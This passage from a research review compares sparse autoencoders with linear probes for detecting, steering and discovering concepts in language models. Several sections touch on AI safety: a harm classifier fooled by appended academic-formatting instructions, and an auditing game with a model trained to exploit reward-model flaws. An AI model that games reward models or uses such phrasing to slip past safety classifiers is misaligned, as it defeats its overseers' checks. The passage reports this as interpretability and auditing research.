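| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
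| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |

The SAE sets usually did best. This is better evidence for them than the forum experiment because every method had the same examples and tasks. The exception was knowledge conflicts on Gemma, where the difference between averages did best. The choice of rule mattered, with success on Llama's sentiment task ranging from 45% to 66%. Some partly random sets of latents beat the top-ranked ones, so the usual rankings don't reliably find the best latents for steering.

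These results suggest that an SAE can help clean up a direction derived from labels, but they don't support using one to avoid labels altogether.

### Where steering and detection disagree

Methods rank differently on detection and steering tests, so a ranking from one is a poor guide to the other. In AxBench, the probe and the difference between averages were equally good detectors, but the difference between averages scored more than twice as high on steering. SAE latents chosen by description were much worse detectors than the probe but better at steering. Liu, Wang and Zou also found that SAE latents mostly steered better than probes, although SAE probes had done worse than ordinary ones on most of the 113 classification datasets.

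*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that probes could detect language models' errors on medical questions, but steering did not correct them. A probe's confidence on a question had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on that question. About 88% of the difference between the two classes of activation overlapped with information the model needed for the task, so steering along that difference would also disturb useful computation.

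Shafran and Geva tried to improve steering with probes by restricting a probe's weights to the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% on Llama-3.1-8B to 118% on Gemma-2-9B, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference between class averages, which needs no training.

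## Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Nearly all tests so far start with a concept someone has already chosen, such as harmful intent or the phrase "living room". That suits probes, which need labels for the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains most of the disappointing results for SAEs. They think SAEs may be a poor choice for working with a known concept but are a good one for finding out which concept matters.

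### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In a detection or steering task, a researcher starts with a known concept, for example to check whether a text mentions dogs or to try to make a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the tasks that Peng and colleagues recommend, the researcher is looking for the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a headline. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be an ordinary one like surprise, because the researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks.

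A latent's errors also do less harm in this kind of task. Once a latent has led the researcher to consider surprise, the researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline that expresses it, then check whether those headlines get more clicks, without using the SAE. The conclusion may still hold even if the latent missed a third of the surprising headlines, whereas a detector built on the same latent would miss a third of its targets.

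Another of their examples is a 2025 Anthropic study that used close relatives of SAEs to examine how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggests that it had picked the rhyme in advance. Experiments that changed the activations supported this. A probe for "rabbit" might have shown the same thing, but someone would first have had to think of training one.

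The distinction fits most of the evidence, but not all. With known concepts, Rakuten's SAE probes found more personal information than its other probes, and sets of latents often steered models better than probe directions did. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may have such uses too. A bigger problem is that few of the studies compare SAEs with other methods, and without a comparison, a success at discovery doesn't show that SAEs are better at it. The main exception is a study of hypothesis generation by the same five researchers who wrote the position paper.

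### Faults in labelled data

One simple kind of discovery is finding out what a classifier has learned from its training data. An SAE probe makes this easier because each of its weights applies to a latent that a person can look up.

In Anthropic's 2024 trial on biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent counted strongly towards "harmless". It responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headers. In three of the synthetic datasets it was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The team then created 900 altered prompts by giving each of 300 harmful prompts three different endings in this style. Both the SAE probe and the ordinary probe classified almost all of them as harmless.

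For comparison, the team also looked for misleading phrases using the raw activations. They took the entries with the largest weights in the ordinary probe and read the texts where those entries were highest. They found polite endings like "Thanks so much for your help!", but the probe still classified most harmful prompts correctly when these were added. Using the SAE exposed a more serious weakness, but a single entry of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, so a fairer comparison would have used the texts with the most extreme scores on the whole probe.

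Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar fault in an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless ones contained questions. Fixing this and other formatting differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the SAE may have contributed to that probe's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues also point out that the SAE needn't belong to the model that the probe will monitor, because the fault is in the data. Researchers could use a public SAE for Gemma 2 to check the training set for a probe on a much larger model.

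Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two of their 113 datasets. The first was CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

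They also trained three classifiers on the original labels: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and an ordinary probe. All three were about equally accurate when measured against the vote. On the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single latent did best and the ordinary probe worst. The latent's lead on these sentences is only weak evidence that it is the better classifier, because a classifier that reproduces the labels closely must fail on sentences with wrong labels. If the overall accuracies were equal, the latent must also have done worse on the other sentences.

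The second dataset was for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The classifiers in this study read only the last token, which is where this difference appeared.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that an ordinary probe could reveal both faults. They ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. On CoLA, most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the ordinary probe classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical.

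However, the team found both faults with latents first, and it is easier to find a fault with a probe when you already know what to look for. The researchers also grant SAEs two advantages. Websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and example texts for many latents, and an SAE probe can separate several independent patterns, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one score. If an ordinary probe relied on both full stops and text length, it might give its highest scores to texts with both features, and a reader could easily notice only one.

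The automatic descriptions still need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone who trusted the description would have reported a fault that didn't exist.

### From latents to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts that each have a measured outcome, such as headlines and how many readers they attracted. A linear model could predict the outcome directly, because the outcome is labelled. The unlabelled part is the reason. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for it in three steps:

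1. Compute an embedding of each text, which is one list of 1,536 numbers for the whole text, and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. Keep the latents that remain.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each of these latents and texts that don't, and ask it to describe the difference.

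Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attract more readers and headlines with a question for the reader attract fewer.

A latent can predict the outcome even if its description doesn't, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much the description can lose. Let S be the difference between the average outcome of texts with a property and texts without it, where outcomes run from 0 to 1. Then

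S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the latent)

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's activity. Suppose headlines that activate a latent succeed 70% of the time and others 50%, so S is 0.2, and the latent is active on 5% of headlines. If precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.9, δ is about 0.1, and the described concept must make a difference of at least about 0.09. If either measure falls to 0.8, δ is about 0.21 and the bound no longer guarantees any difference. Descriptions often match the latent less well than that, so researchers still have to test the hypotheses on the texts themselves.

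Movva and colleagues tested their method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three competing methods. On artificial datasets with known answers, its F1 was at least 0.06 higher. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models. One pass through the SAE gives a text's value for every latent, whereas those methods need a separate call to a language model for each concept and text.

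The competing approaches included topic models, counts of short word sequences and asking a language model to propose hypotheses. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE also beat a version of the method that skipped the SAE and picked entries of the embedding directly. This comparison is the most useful because it isolates what the SAE adds. The result is good evidence that SAEs are useful for studying text, but it doesn't show whether they find the concepts that a language model uses. The comparison with language models dates from early 2025 and rests partly on the premise that a model can process only a few examples at a time, which is less true of newer models.

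A significant hypothesis can still be misleading. A latent for North Dakota might predict a speaker's party only because of who represents that state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that a researcher can name such factors and account for them when selecting latents.

Other researchers use latents to study what language models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats latents as tags on each text and compares how often they appear in different models' answers. It found that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Peng and colleagues also cite a study that used latents to examine the human preference data chatbots are trained on, and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

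### A search inside a neutrino model

Physics allows a stricter test because researchers can compare latents with measurements. IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, records faint light from passing particles. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a transformer that estimates the direction a neutrino came from.

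The team ranked the latents by how well each one detected a chosen property, then tested the best candidates on new events. They also compared events that were alike in five other respects, such as the number of light pulses, to make sure that a latent wasn't tracking one of those instead. The strongest latent responded to bright events with little noise. Its AUROC was 0.91, which fell to 0.79 when the events were matched in those five respects. Most of the 1,024 latents didn't correspond to anything the team tested.

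Linear probes recovered more than individual SAE latents did. One probe predicted the error in the model's estimate of direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for this. Probes also recovered measures of an event's shape, and no latent did. The activations contained this information, but the SAE had not captured it in a single latent.

The validated latents all matched properties that the physicists had chosen beforehand. The search for unexpected concepts found some candidate latents that varied with the direction a particle came from, but none passed the matching test. Two of the five matched properties describe that direction, so if the team used the same test here, these candidates had little chance of passing.

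Deleting the SAE latent for bright, clean events changed the error in direction by only 0.034 degrees, about as little as deleting unrelated latents. The model was representing information about the quality of an event that its direction estimate barely used. The team therefore trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error. Among the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when the team selected events by the best single detector measurement. The second output was trained on known errors, like a probe, but the team built it because of the SAE result and later used the SAE to identify which properties it used.

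The findings also varied between training runs. The team trained four SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent for bright, clean events passed the tests in three of them, but a latent for noisy events passed in only one.

### Do two runs find the same concepts?

If an SAE lists the concepts a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the directions were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

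Only 30% of latents were shared between runs for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU ones.

Latents found in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar latent. Good descriptions are weak evidence that a latent is real, since latents from untrained networks get them too. But if this one is real, anyone who trained only the other SAE would have missed it.

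In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This was higher than in the earlier study, but the model was different and the SAEs were smaller. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

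Deleting the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often.

Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that region differently, much as two people could lay differently rotated grids over the same map and still describe every point on it. In that case, no single run's latents are the correct set. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained an SAE starting from them. This SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well.

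More training data helps, but so far it has not solved the problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows how many latents were shared with the larger run on Gemma-2-2B, by nearly the same definition as Paulo and Belrose's:

| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
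|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. These figures compare runs with different amounts of data, so they don't show whether two runs with 500 million tokens each would agree if they had different random starts. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs on Pythia were trained on 8 billion tokens and still shared only 42% of their latents, although that was a different model.

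A latent that appears in only one run may still lead to a true finding for someone looking for hypotheses about headlines, because they can test each hypothesis separately. But the absence of a latent for deceiving users doesn't show that a model has no such concept, because another run might have found one.

### Describing activations in words

SAEs are no longer the only way to search activations without labels. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaces the list of latents with a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

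‖h − rebuilt h‖²

and rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second succeed. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that still worked as a code. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Without those descriptions, a researcher probably wouldn't have known which label to choose for a probe.

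The team also compared the method with SAEs in an auditing test. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to discover their common cause. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools.

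SAEs did not reliably help, even though this is the task that Peng and colleagues consider them best suited to. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The SAE's training text didn't include the documents that had taught the model about these flaws, and in an earlier study, an SAE trained on those documents did help. The natural language autoencoder wasn't trained on them either, but both its halves started as copies of the altered model, which had already learned from them. When the agent could search only the original pretraining text, it usually found the documents without either tool.

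The descriptions also contain many false statements, including quotes that never appeared in the text. Their general themes are more reliable than their details, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Like latents, the descriptions are best used as suggestions to check by other means.

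### A return to single neurons

The case for using SAEs in this search also assumes that a model's own neurons are too hard to read. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues called neurons the next best tool for finding accidental patterns in data, but considered them less interpretable and less specific than latents. Peng and colleagues also argue that studying individual neurons doesn't reveal a model's concepts. The assumption became less secure in late 2026, when Cammarata, and separately Shone and Dunlap, found that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought.

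Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model rather than the product of a separate training run, so everyone who studies the model finds the same ones. But a concept may be spread over many neurons, and the residual stream, where most SAEs are trained, has no neurons. Even readable neurons aren't necessarily a good source of new ideas. Repeating the search for hypotheses about headlines with an open model's neurons instead of SAE latents would show how much the SAE adds.
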